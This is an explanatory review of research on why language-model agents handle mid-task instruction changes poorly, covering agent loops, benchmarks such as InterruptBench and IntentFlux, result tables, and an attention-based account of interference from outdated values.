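# Why capable language-model agents adapt poorly when instructions change mid-task

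## What an agent must do when its instructions change

A language-model agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task using tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", a definition many developers share. An agent can spend minutes or hours on one request, long enough for the user to notice a mistake in it, remember a missing detail or want something else.

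According to OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, a guide for programmers, users can send new instructions to the GPT-6 models while a response is still running, which GPT-5.6 and earlier models did not support. An update is a message that adds to, revises, retracts or replaces an instruction while the agent is working. The current intent is what the user wants after every update so far. Agents often fail to act on it and instead finish the old task, mix the old task with the new one, or report a result computed from outdated settings.

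### The agent loop

This is hard partly because of what the model has in front of it when the update arrives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, facts about the computer and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a final message.

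An agent's history and the environment state carry over from one step to the next. The history is the text of earlier messages, reasoning, actions and tool results, which the model reads before each new step. The environment state is what the agent's actions have changed outside that text, such as edited files, filled form fields and purchased shares.

An update normally erases nothing in either Codex or GitHub's coding agent. Codex keeps the old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one, because the provider can reuse earlier computation only where the beginning of the prompt is identical. Even when a setting such as the working folder changes mid-task, Codex where possible adds a message about the change and leaves the earlier message alone. GitHub's *Steering and queueing* explains that a correction enters the conversation as a new user message just before the next call to the model. In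 its example, a user asks for a login system based on sessions and then writes "Actually, use JWT tokens instead of sessions" (the two are different ways of keeping a person logged in). The model then receives the request for sessions, any work it has already done on them, and finally the one-line correction that overrules both.

OpenAI warns programmers that steering an agent with a new message mid-task does not undo its earlier actions or cancel tools that have already started. It also warns that the "accepted" signal means only that the message is in the queue, so the agent may well complete one more action under the old instruction after the user presses send. GitHub advises users who want a significant change of direction to consider stopping the agent and starting again.

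An agent's history usually only grows, but Codex replaces it with a shorter version when it gets too long, a step known as compaction, and Anthropic also recommends clearing old tool results. These measures are meant to save space and don't reliably remove outdated information. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Users Change Their Minds* that a compressed history can keep both a superseded detail and its replacement. A conclusion the agent drew from the old detail can also remain after the detail is gone, because the summary doesn't record where the conclusion came from.

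The model draws on its history through attention, the mechanism that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) put at the centre of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. For each token (a word or piece of a word), an attention head computes a relevance score s for every token it can see. The weight on token i is exp(s_i) divided by the sum of exp(s_j) over all visible tokens j, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' contents. The weights are positive and always sum to one, so, as *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) notes, the model cannot lower them all at once. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, describe this total as a fixed budget. An outdated address in the history therefore keeps some weight, however small, and the new address gets more weight than the old one only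 if it scores higher. Some current models work differently. Most layers of Kimi K3, for example, replace this kind of attention with a running memory of fixed size, and its remaining layers have a gate that lets a head output nothing.

### Four kinds of change

Updates differ in how much of the earlier request they leave standing. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind* (a different paper from the one by Zhang and colleagues, despite the title), distinguish additions, revisions and retractions. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, also study a switch to another task. A user looking for somewhere to eat could produce all of them:

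- Addition: after asking for a good restaurant in New York, the user mentions being vegan.
- Revision: the user wants Brooklyn, not New York in general.
- Retraction: the vegan guest has cancelled, so any menu will do.
- Switch: the user has seen enough restaurants and wants the agent to book a table at one.

Zhang and colleagues give exact definitions of the changes within a single task. Let G be the set of goals now in force. An addition turns G into G ∪ {g}, a retraction turns it into G \ {g}, and a revision replaces g with g′, giving (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}. Applying the changes in order yields the current intent. A program with a list of the changes can do this easily, but an agent has only the conversation and must work out from the wording which goal each message affects and whether the message removes anything.

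A switch is more complicated because the agent must keep part of the old task. Tack and colleagues describe it as a change of function, such as from finding a restaurant to booking one, in which shared details such as the city carry over. An agent can therefore fail by dropping too much or by keeping too much. A single message can also combine several of these kinds of change.

These labels describe how an update changes the request, not how much work the agent has to undo. Even an addition, which seems the mildest case because the user takes nothing back, can require the agent to undo work. If the agent has already filled the gap with its own guess, it must remove that guess and everything it built on it.

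### The trip to Carnegie Mellon

One such case comes from InterruptBench, a test collection that Zou and colleagues built by inserting updates into tasks on working websites. The task is to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The agent opens the directions page of an online map, enters downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point and clicks "Go". It then receives a message that the trip should start from Randyland, an art site elsewhere in the city. The message resets neither the agent nor the web page. Zou and colleagues classify the message as an addition, although the "From" field already contains a different origin and the map has already computed a route from it.

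Suppose driving from downtown takes 10 minutes and walking takes 70, a difference of 60, while driving from Randyland takes 15 minutes and walking takes 100, a difference of 85. To get from the message to the answer, 85 minutes, the agent has to do four things.

1. Accept the update. The agent must treat the message as a real change to this task. If it takes the message for a remark about some other trip, or suspects a mistake, it leaves the map alone and reports 60.
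2. Use the new value over the old one. Downtown is now an old value, an earlier setting that the update has replaced but that is still in the context. An agent can accept the change and still have downtown come out when it next needs a starting point. It then reports 60.
3. Change the plan. Before the message, what remained was to read off the driving time, select walking, read off the walking time and subtract. Every one of those actions still works on the page, and an agent that simply carries on with them reports 60.
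4. Correct the form field and recompute. The agent must type Randyland into the "From" field, trigger a new calculation and read both times again. If it plans all this but reads the times before the new route has loaded, it reports 60.

The order of the steps matters somewhat, since an agent that rejects the message has no reason to edit the field. But getting one step right doesn't guarantee the next. For example, an agent could summarize the new request correctly and then take its numbers from the old route.

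Some mistakes leave recognizable signs. An agent that recomputes the walk from Randyland but reuses the driving time already in its history will report 90, which is wrong for both trips and suggests that it only partly corrected its work. An agent may also put the new value in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues commonly found this error when they inspected tasks in which the model fills in a function's arguments. In the map example, the agent would enter Randyland as the destination. An answer of 60, though, could come from a failure at any of the four steps.

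An automatic grader reveals even less, because it only checks whether the agent met the final goal. Zou and colleagues designed InterruptBench so that leaving out any update changes the correct answer, which means an agent can't ignore an update and still be right. However, this doesn't show why an agent went wrong. Zhang and colleagues took a similar precaution in their test collection, IntentFlux, where they kept a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the grade. They acknowledge that tracing a failure to a particular outdated item still requires inspecting what the agent did.

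Inspecting a failed run helps, but it can leave several explanations open. In the failing run that Zou and colleagues describe, the agent may acknowledge the message, yet the "From" field and the route still use the old origin. They conclude that the agent treated the update as a surface-level message and did not carry it through to the web page. That is reasonable, but the field would also stay unchanged if the agent never accepted the change, reverted to the old address, or continued with its earlier plan. An acknowledgement makes outright rejection less likely, but a model can write "understood" and then give the message no further weight.

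The update may also have had nothing to do with the failure. Perhaps the agent can't use the directions page properly and would have gotten the comparison wrong from any starting point. A full-information baseline tests this by giving the agent the final instruction, including Randyland, at the start. If the agent fails there too, there is little reason to blame the change of instructions.

### Five explanations

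Researchers have proposed or tested several explanations of where the process fails, and more than one can often fit the same failed run.

Interference is the failure to use the current value of a detail because its old values compete with it. *Unable to Forget* (2025) isolates this problem by repeatedly overwriting the same entries and asking the model for the latest ones. In action continuation, the agent identifies what the user now wants but keeps repeating the kind of action already in its history. This would fit the finding in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) that most tested models identified a new goal but still failed to stick to it. In anchoring, the agent has read the update but gives too much weight to the first goal or its own first assumption, perhaps because it treats the new message as unreliable. In a reconciliation failure, the agent does not find and change the parts of the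 environment state that the update has made wrong. For example, the trading agents in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) could fail by not selling shares they had bought for an earlier goal. An agent may also fail for reasons other than poor adaptation, such as a task that is too hard, a conversation that is too long or a flawed test.

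## How often agents fail after a change, and what the figures leave open

Most studies of changing instructions report how often agents succeed after an update. Fewer include a full-information baseline to compare this with.

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first attempts to measure how quickly agents react to a change of goal. The team assembled 315 customer-service tasks in which a simulated customer moves from one goal to another. They counted the turns from the new request to the agent's acknowledgement, to its first relevant tool call and to the completion of the new goal. If the customer changes goal at turn 10 and these events follow at turns 12, 13 and 15, the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns. The headline recovery rate, however, requires only that the agent acknowledge the new goal and not hand the customer to a human. GPT-4o's 92.2% on airline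 tasks therefore doesn't show how often it completed the new goal. The contrasting 48.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash has no matching entry in the detailed results, because the team ran out of credits for that test.

### Updates during web tasks

InterruptBench, which Zou and colleagues released in April 2026, counts completed tasks instead. It builds on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 human-checked tasks on five working websites: a forum, a code-hosting site, an online shop, a content management system for shops and a map. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task in three versions, and the researchers reviewed the rewrites by hand. The first request is incomplete in one version, mistaken in another and too restrictive in the third, and a later message corrects it. The request and the correction together amount to the original task, so the original grader still works.

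The agent first carries out the initial request to the end without interruption, and the test program counts its actions. The program then replays the run up to 60% of that count, inserts the message and lets the agent continue. In a run of ten actions, for example, the message arrives after the sixth. Zou and colleagues measure success as

SR(k) = (1/N) Σ 1[τ_i ≤ k],

where N is the number of tasks, τ_i is the number of actions the agent takes after the update before it succeeds on task i, and the bracket counts as 1 if τ_i is at most k and as 0 otherwise. SR(10) is thus the share of tasks that the agent completes within ten actions of the update.

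When the update was an addition, success after 30 actions ranged from about 23% for Mistral Large 3 to about 55% for Claude Opus 4.5. Between the tenth action and the thirtieth, success rose only from about 50% to about 55% for Opus, from 40% to 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 33% to 38% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Zou and colleagues conclude that most adaptation happens in the first few actions after the update. Another possible explanation for the plateau is that, with 60% of the original run already done, agents capable of the task have little left to do and the others gain little from twenty more actions.

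For comparison, each model also ran every task without receiving the message, but the grader still marked the result against the final intent. The table shows success rates with and without the message, calculated from the task counts that Zou and colleagues report.

| Model | Addition: with / without | Revision: with / without | Retraction: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% / 13% | 54% / 2% | 52% / 30% |
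| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% / 13% | 41% / 4% | 39% / 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% / 8% | 37% / 5% | 38% / 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% / 12% | 26% / 2% | 30% / 16% |
| Qwen3 | 27% / 8% | 26% / 1% | 28% / 20% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% / 8% | 18% / 2% | 19% / 13% |

Agents do use the updates. When the instructions are revised, almost no agent succeeds without the update message, but Opus succeeds on more than half of the tasks with it.

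Every update should change the correct answer, yet Opus got 30% of the retraction tasks right without being told that the user had dropped a constraint. Perhaps it had overlooked the constraint, or the constraint made no difference on the actual website. So an agent that succeeds on a retraction task may not have adapted to anything. The revision tasks have much less of this problem.

The kind of update also makes little difference. Opus succeeds on 52% to 55% of tasks whether it has to fill a gap, replace a wrong value or drop a constraint, and no other model's rates differ by more than about five percentage points across the three. If old values in the context were the main obstacle, success rates would probably be lower for revisions than for additions by a wider margin. All three versions share the same final task, and its difficulty may explain much of the failure.

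### Which tasks an update rescues

Zou and colleagues also sort the tasks by whether the agent succeeded in each of the two runs. For updates that added a requirement, Opus succeeded only with the update on 70 tasks, both times on 21, neither time on 73, and only without the update on one. Each model had between one and five tasks in that last group, so an added requirement rarely ruined a run that would otherwise have met the final intent.

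The appendix captions for revision and retraction reverse the labels of the two mixed groups; the main text defines them correctly. If the captions were right, Opus would have completed 89 revision tasks without the correction and only four with it, which contradicts the success curves.

After an update, agents mostly write more text rather than take more actions. Under addition, the average number of actions changed by less than one for every model, while the average output grew by between 38 tokens for Qwen3 and 1,699 for Haiku. Much of this growth comes from tasks that the agent failed both with and without the update, on which Haiku wrote about 2,600 more tokens with the update. Haiku took 2.3 fewer actions on the 52 tasks it rescued, although Zou and colleagues state that weaker models need extra actions to rescue a task. The figure they cite, 6.67 more actions for Haiku, comes from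 the three tasks it got wrong only after the update.

The 73 tasks that Opus failed both times matter most here, but Zou and colleagues can't explain them because they didn't include a full-information baseline, in which the agent has the update from the start. Their comparison run omits the update, so it shows how much the information helps but not how much receiving it late hurts performance.

Results for individual websites suggest that difficulty may play a large part. With the update at 60%, Opus completed 71% of the tasks on the content management system but only 31% of those on the map. The map may be hard to use, or map tasks may leave more for the agent to correct, as in the Carnegie Mellon example, where the old starting point was already in the form.

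*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison on other web tasks, though only for added requirements. It gave five newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the same 30 tasks in two forms, one with all requirements at the start and one with some arriving during the run. The share of requirements satisfied was higher with late delivery in 32% of the model–task pairs, lower in 28% and the same in 40%. With late delivery, Opus 5.5 did worse on both of the task collections in the test, by 0.11 and 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-6.1 Sol did better on both, by 0.08 and 0.12. Averaged over all five models, scores were about 0.01 higher with late delivery.

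Thirty tasks are too few to settle what happens to any one model, but the results make it hard to attribute InterruptBench's 45% failure rate for Opus under addition to the interruption. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues inspected the runs, they found that receiving a request in stages can guide an agent towards the goal, but can also force it to redo work until it runs out of steps.

### One update or three

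In another experiment, Zou and colleagues mixed additions, revisions and retractions and gave the agent up to three updates per task. Success rates rose with the number of updates. Opus completed 5% of the tasks with no updates, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Over the same range, Sonnet's rate rose from 4% to 41% and Mistral Large 3's from 3% to 14%.

This doesn't mean that agents cope well with users who keep changing their minds, because each update contains information that the correct answer depends on, and an agent that has received only one of the three lacks information it needs. It is fairer to compare agents that have received everything. Opus got 42% right when the missing information came in three messages and 52% to 55% when it came in one. Repeated change may explain that gap of 10 to 13 points, but the first request in the three-update version also has more things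 wrong with it.

DeepSeek-V3.1 is the only model that did worse with three updates than with two. Its score fell from 21.2% to 20.6%, a difference of one task out of 165. Zou and colleagues suggest that later updates can interfere with information from earlier ones, but a one-task difference is weak evidence for that.

### Early and late updates

The later an update arrives, the more finished work it may invalidate. Zou and colleagues tested whether this matters by placing the update at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the original run. Between the earliest and latest positions, Opus improved from 47% to 57%, while Haiku fell from 44% to 24% and DeepSeek-V3.1 from 30% to 24%. They conclude that large models can repair their earlier work, while smaller ones are hindered by it.

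The table behind this conclusion contains errors. DeepSeek's results at 40%, 60% and 80% are identical to Haiku's on all five websites, and Mistral's results at 80% are identical to Qwen3's. Two models would not plausibly tie on every website at three positions, so somebody probably copied rows to the wrong place. The rows shared by DeepSeek and Haiku probably belong to DeepSeek, because their figure at 60% is 28%, which is close to DeepSeek's 30% in the main addition experiment and far from Haiku's 38%. Haiku's decline, the steepest in the table, may therefore not exist.

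Without the doubtful rows, there is little evidence that late updates hurt weaker models in particular. DeepSeek, if the rows are its own, drops from 50 completed tasks to 40, and Qwen3 drops from 52 to 46. But Sonnet, the second-strongest model in the group, also drops, from 78 to 70, and only Opus clearly benefits from a later update.

Timing an update by a fixed share of the run is also a problem, because that point can fall at different stages of the task for different agents. In DynaRev, an update arrives when the agent reaches a defined stage, such as seeing the first search results. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that this moment came, on average, 57% of the way through the length of a run on the initial request alone. That is close to InterruptBench's 60%, but on the median task the agents were spread over 36 percentage points. At the 60% mark, one agent may be reading results while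 another is still looking for the search page.

Newer coding agents show nearly the opposite pattern to the one in InterruptBench. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) tested 17 agents on tasks from real software projects. It saved the history and files at one of nine points, then continued twice from that state, once undisturbed and once with a change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the undisturbed continuations and 25% of the changed ones, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 62% and 18%.

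To study timing, Huang and colleagues gave credit only if both continuations succeeded or the agent had already finished before the change. Astra scored 20 percentage points lower when the change came at the last three positions than at the first three, and Fable 5.1 scored 15 lower. Some weaker agents scored slightly higher with late changes, including GLM-5.3-Flash, which gained 3 percentage points. But those agents' scores had little room to fall, since GLM-5.3-Flash averaged only about 5%. So the strongest agents have no general advantage with late changes, and in this test their scores dropped the most.

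The fall from 67% to 25% covers all twelve kinds of change in SWE-Shift, only three of which concern what the agent has to do: a newly disclosed constraint, a correction and a revised goal. The other nine alter the files, tools, outside effects or evidence that the agent relies on, so the fall does not measure how often agents fail when instructions change. Newly disclosed constraints were hard for the agents, with 13 of the 17 scoring zero and the best, Fable 5.1, scoring 16%.

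The changed continuations also have extra checks. For example, the agent may have to recheck the project's current state before it edits anything, and it fails if it skips this step, even when its code works. The undisturbed continuation keeps the old task, so it shows that the agent could have finished that task, but the changed task may itself be harder.

### The same final task with and without changes

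In July 2026 Microsoft Research published a study with a proper full-information baseline. Tack and colleagues took existing questions with known answers and built conversations backwards from them. GPT 5.1 first splits a question into what the user wants and the details that apply. It then invents wrong values for some details, which the user will later correct, and writes earlier questions that could plausibly lead to the real one. A scheduling program orders these pieces so that each wrong value appears before its correction and the last turn completes the original question. The original grader can then mark the final answer.

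In one of their examples, the user asks for the name of an ancient village, dating to A.D. 1350, in a National Historic Landmark near Santa Fe. In the longer version, the user might first ask which landmarks near Santa Fe protect ancestral Pueblo sites, then ask about the village, giving its date as 1400 and later correcting it to 1350. By the last message, the user's request is the same as in the original question.

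The main experiment has seven turns: an opening message followed by two additions, two revisions and two switches to another task. The agent responds after every turn, but only the last response counts. Tack and colleagues used 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 100 database questions from BIRD-SQL, 100 search questions from BrowseComp+ and 50 software repairs from SWE-Bench Verified. The table shows accuracy in percent, first when the agent gets the full question at the start and then after the seven turns.

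| Model | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99 → 83 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
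| Kimi K2.5 | 97 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

The mathematics column is the most convincing. All nine models solve nearly every problem when they see it whole, and all nine lose between 16 and 22 points, so the difficulty of the problems can't explain much of the loss. The software column is the least convincing, because it covers only 50 tasks, each worth two points, and at least some scores fell to zero because agents ran out of tool calls. Among the six models that didn't fall to zero, the change ranges from nothing for DeepSeek V3.2 to a loss of 18 points for GPT 5.2.

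### Revising a detail costs little, switching tasks costs more

Tack and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately, applying it twice. These are the results for GPT 5.5, the newer of the two models in this test.

| Changes | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, full question at the start | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two additions | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
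| Two revisions | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Two revisions and two switches | 84.5 | 68 | 54 | 80 |
| All six changes | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Revision alone barely lowers accuracy. On GSM8K, GPT 5.5 drops from 99% to 97%, a difference of four problems out of 200. On SWE-Bench it rises from 86% to 90%, but that is a difference of two tasks out of 50 and no reason to think that revisions help. GPT 5.1 loses at most two points on three of the four datasets, but drops from 72% to 62% on SWE-Bench.

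GPT 5.5 is rarely misled when there are only two revisions, even though each revision leaves an old value in the context. This is evidence against any explanation in which the presence of an old value is enough to mislead the agent.

Switching tasks hurts performance much more on two of the datasets. GPT 5.5 falls from 99% to 87.5% on GSM8K, a drop of 23 problems, and from 80% to 65% on BIRD-SQL. One reason may be that a short message can leave out much of what the agent needs. In one BIRD-SQL conversation the user writes "Hold on, instead of listing them, I want the count." The agent must drop the old question but keep three earlier conditions, that the customers are women, were born before 1950, and are in the district of Sokolov. A revision message contains the value that matters, whereas after a switch the agent has to work out which earlier details still apply. GPT 5.1 was also less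 accurate at naming the current goal after a switch than after other changes.

On GSM8K, four models did substantially worse when additions or revisions followed the last switch than when the final question came right after it.

Tack and colleagues overstate their results when they describe switching as consistently the hardest kind of change. On BrowseComp+, GPT 5.5 scores 62% after two switches but only 46% after two additions, which is 19 points lower than when it receives all the clues at once. More changes don't always lower the score, either. On BIRD-SQL, the score is 71% after all six changes together but 65% after two switches alone. Some of this is probably noise, since there were only 100 questions for each of these two datasets. The pattern is more regular on GSM8K, which had twice as many.

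Conversation length doesn't seem to cause the drop in accuracy, at least on GSM8K. GPT 5.1 scored 87% with one change of each kind over four turns. When Tack and colleagues extended the conversation to seven turns by repeating messages without changing anything, it scored 87.5%. With two changes of each kind over seven turns, it scored 82%.

Losses are much larger in IntentFlux, a test collection by Zhang and colleagues that uses more revisions. These are additions, replacements and withdrawals, with no task switches. Eight models fully solved 58% to 64% of 125 tasks when they saw the final request directly, but 18% to 26% after the heaviest changes. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, fell from 59% to 18%, a loss of 41 points (95% confidence interval 30 to 51).

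These results are compatible with the small effect of revision in Tack and colleagues' test, because the two tests differ so much in how much revision they include. The heaviest setting in IntentFlux allows up to five discarded values for every part of the request and up to five withdrawn constraints, and in a calibration run such conversations averaged 37 turns. Even the lightest setting, with at most one discarded value per part and one withdrawn constraint, lowered Opus 4.7's score by 25 points. Length is again not the main reason. In a control with the same number of turns but no revisions, the average task score was 0.73, compared with 0.78 for a single turn and 0.47 for the conversation with revisions.

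Neither study quite tests an agent interrupted in the middle of its work. Tack and colleagues deliver each change only after the agent has answered or submitted something, and by default they announce it with stock phrases such as "Wait, I need to correct that," which make a correction easy to spot. The main IntentFlux test requires a final answer at the end of a conversation. When Zhang and colleagues tested agents that use tools in simulated services such as food delivery and travel booking, the loss was smaller. Partial credit fell by 0.10 compared with a run that had the final request from the start, and the share of tasks fully completed didn't change.

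## The view that old information wins over the update

Two revisions barely hurt GPT 5.5 in Tack and colleagues' test, but the much heavier revision in IntentFlux lowered scores sharply. Interference could explain the difference, with agents using an outdated value more often when the history contains more of them. Psychologists call the human version proactive interference, as when someone who parks in a different spot every morning walks to yesterday's spot in the evening.

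### Overwriting a value hundreds of times

The simplest demonstration doesn't involve an agent. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun gave models a long list of updates to 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "tools", and asked for the latest value of each. Each key received between 3 and 400 values, mixed in with updates to the other keys. In a short example, "visual art" goes from Braque to Pollock to Basquiat to seascape, so the right answer is seascape.

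Accuracy declined log-linearly, falling by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubled. The decline was slower for larger models. When there were few updates, most wrong answers were values from just before the latest update. With more updates, the wrong answers came from much earlier in the list, and with the most updates, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

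A list with more updates is also longer, so Wang and Sun ran another test that held length constant. Every list had 46 keys with 125 or 350 updates each, and only the number of keys the model had to report varied. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly 100% right when it had to report two keys and less than 5% when it had to report all 46. Wang and Sun conclude that interference limits accuracy independently of length.

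But this result also counts against a simple version of the interference view. The two keys each had at least 124 old values, which did almost no harm when the model had little else to report. An agent in the middle of a task usually needs a few details at a time rather than 46.

Wang and Sun inserted an instruction telling models to forget all previous updates to a key, but at 100 updates per key it improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. Errors then clustered around the values just before the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange worked better. In it, a user asks for all the values, an assistant answers, and the user announces a new batch. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. So models can set old values aside to some extent, but simply telling them to doesn't reliably work.

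In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models similar lists and asked for either the first or the latest value of each key. With three values per key, the models averaged about 94% on both questions. With 300, they got 25% of the first values right but only 3% of the latest. Every model did worse on the latest values overall, though the gap was small for Claude 4.5 Opus.

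The first values may have been easier to find because they came at the start of the list, before the updates, while the latest values were scattered among updates to other keys. Also, when the models failed to give the latest value, they gave an earlier value of the same key only 56% of the time. In another 42.5% of failures, they gave no value.

The two studies disagree about whether bigger models resist interference better. Wang and Sun found that they do. Chattaraj and Raj found almost no relation between size and accuracy on the latest values, but their size estimates are hard to trust. For example, they list both GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5-nano at 2.5 trillion parameters.

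How badly a model does also depends on the format of the test. In *Compress and Forget*, Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026) repeatedly changed one attribute of one person, such as a favourite colour, and then asked for the current value. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, stayed at 96% or above until the attribute had taken 32 values, and dropped to 81% at 64. Across three small models, 2,007 of the 2,009 errors were old values. Compressing the models to 4-bit numbers, a common way to save memory, reduced accuracy, and Qwen's fell from 81% to 68%.

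### The same length without old values

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of whether old values hurt performance. Its test prompts repeatedly reassign one variable and include enough unrelated lines to reach 20, 40 or 80 lines. The control prompts are just as long but give the variable only one value.

Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect on the control at every length. With two old values, it got 91% right in 20-line prompts, 85% in 40-line prompts and 70% in 80-line prompts. With eight old values, it got 51%, 45% and 38% at the same lengths. Long prompts were therefore harmless on their own but made the effect of old values worse. Of the 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable, and the other two were values from elsewhere in the prompt.

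Larger models made the same mistake, but only after many more reassignments. With 64 old values in 320 lines, GPT-4o gave an old value on 7 of 50 prompts and Qwen2.5-72B on 11 of 50. Both got every control prompt right.

Qwen2.5-7B did much worse with eight old values in Guo and colleagues' test than with 31 in Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati's. Guo and colleagues put unrelated lines between the assignments, which may be part of the reason. These studies don't establish how many old values a model can handle in general.

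### Which old value comes back

Interference and anchoring can be hard to tell apart because both lead the agent to act on outdated information. If the cause is anchoring, the agent should return to the very first value, whereas interference could make it return to any earlier one. The value it returns to is therefore evidence about the cause, but the studies disagree on which value that is.

In Guo and colleagues' test, the most common old-value error was to give the most recent old value. This accounted for all of Qwen2.5-7B's old-value errors with two old values, 81% with four and 44% with eight. Random choice among the old values would give 50%, 25% and 12.5%. The first value never appeared in these errors.

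Wang and Sun also found that errors were close to the latest value under light load but shifted towards the earliest values as the load grew. Chattaraj and Raj found the reverse under light load. With three values per key, the old values that models returned were mostly early ones, with an average position of 0.12 on a scale from 0 (the start) to 1 (the end). The average moved towards the middle with more updates.

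I'd expect two such similar tests to agree at three or so updates, and it isn't clear why they don't.

 The models were different, and at that level Chattaraj and Raj had few errors to analyse, probably most of them from the weakest models.

Most agent tests can't settle the matter either, because when the user changes a detail only once, the first value and the most recent old value are the same.

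### Why several old values can outweigh the current one

Guo and colleagues explain the errors with a simplified transformer that has one attention layer. It looks back at the assignments of a variable and copies one of them, and the chance of copying each value equals its attention weight. Let s_c be the score of the current value and s_1 to s_k the scores of k old ones. The odds of the current value against all the old ones together are

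P(current) / P(old) = exp(s_c/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T),

where the sum runs over the k old values. T is the temperature, which sets how much a difference in scores matters: the higher it is, the more evenly attention spreads.

Unrelated text takes attention from the current and old values in equal proportion, so it doesn't affect these odds. Each additional old value lowers the odds, even if the current value's score stays the same.

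If all the scores are equal, the odds are 1 to k. With eight old values, the current value then has a chance of 1/9, or 11%. To do better, it needs a higher score. Suppose it leads every old value by Δ. The odds become exp(Δ/T)/k, and a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1, so

exp(Δ/T) = 9k, which gives Δ = T ln(9k).

To reach 90%, the current value needs a lead of T ln 9 (about 2.2T) over one old value, T ln 72 (about 4.3T) over eight, and about 7.7T over 256. A general result in *Sessa* (2026) gives nearly the same figure for eight old values, where a lead of T ln 80 (about 4.4T) is always enough.

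The required lead grows slowly, by about 0.7T each time the number of old values doubles. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if scores stay within fixed limits, the weight on every item shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n increases. Enough old values will therefore always together outweigh the update if its lead stays the same.

A model with a constant lead of 4.3T would choose the current value 99% of the time against one old value, 97% against two, 90% against eight, 53% against 64 and 22% against 256. This pattern would explain why two revisions do so little harm. It also roughly matches the log-linear decline, because the middle of the curve is nearly straight when the number of old values is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

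The current value may score only slightly higher than the old one because assignments of the same variable look similar. "Start from downtown" and "start from Randyland" match a question about the starting point equally well, and only their order shows which is current. Many models represent order with rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors used for matching by an angle that depends on position. Guo and colleagues prove that this encoding alone doesn't guarantee a higher score for the more recent value, because the score rises and falls with distance like a sum of waves.

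In their example, the wave repeats every ten positions. A current value 1 position back beats an old value 5 positions back by about 6 to 1. If both move five positions further back, the old value wins by the same margin, even though the current value is still the more recent one.

Real models have many layers and can learn to identify the last assignment, so the lead they give the latest value may grow with the number of old values. The calculation also gives every old value the same score, so it can't explain why recent old values come back more often than earlier ones. Nor can it explain why unrelated lines made Qwen's errors more frequent. It shows how a model could choose the wrong value without losing any information, but finding out whether real models do this requires experiments on their internals.

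### The current value is often still readable

Guo and colleagues wrote 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences about meals, music and learning styles. Qwen2.5-7B gave the user's current preference in 471 of them and an old one in 589.

They then used a linear probe to check whether the model had lost the current value. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. This one used the final-layer activations just before the answer and assigned a probability to each of 21 possible values. They tested it only on dialogues that weren't in its training data.

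When the model wrongly gave an old value, most of the information about the current value was still present. On these errors, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, while probes trained on shuffled labels gave it only 3% to 6%. Adjusted for prompt length, the probability was about 7 percentage points lower on these errors than on correct answers.

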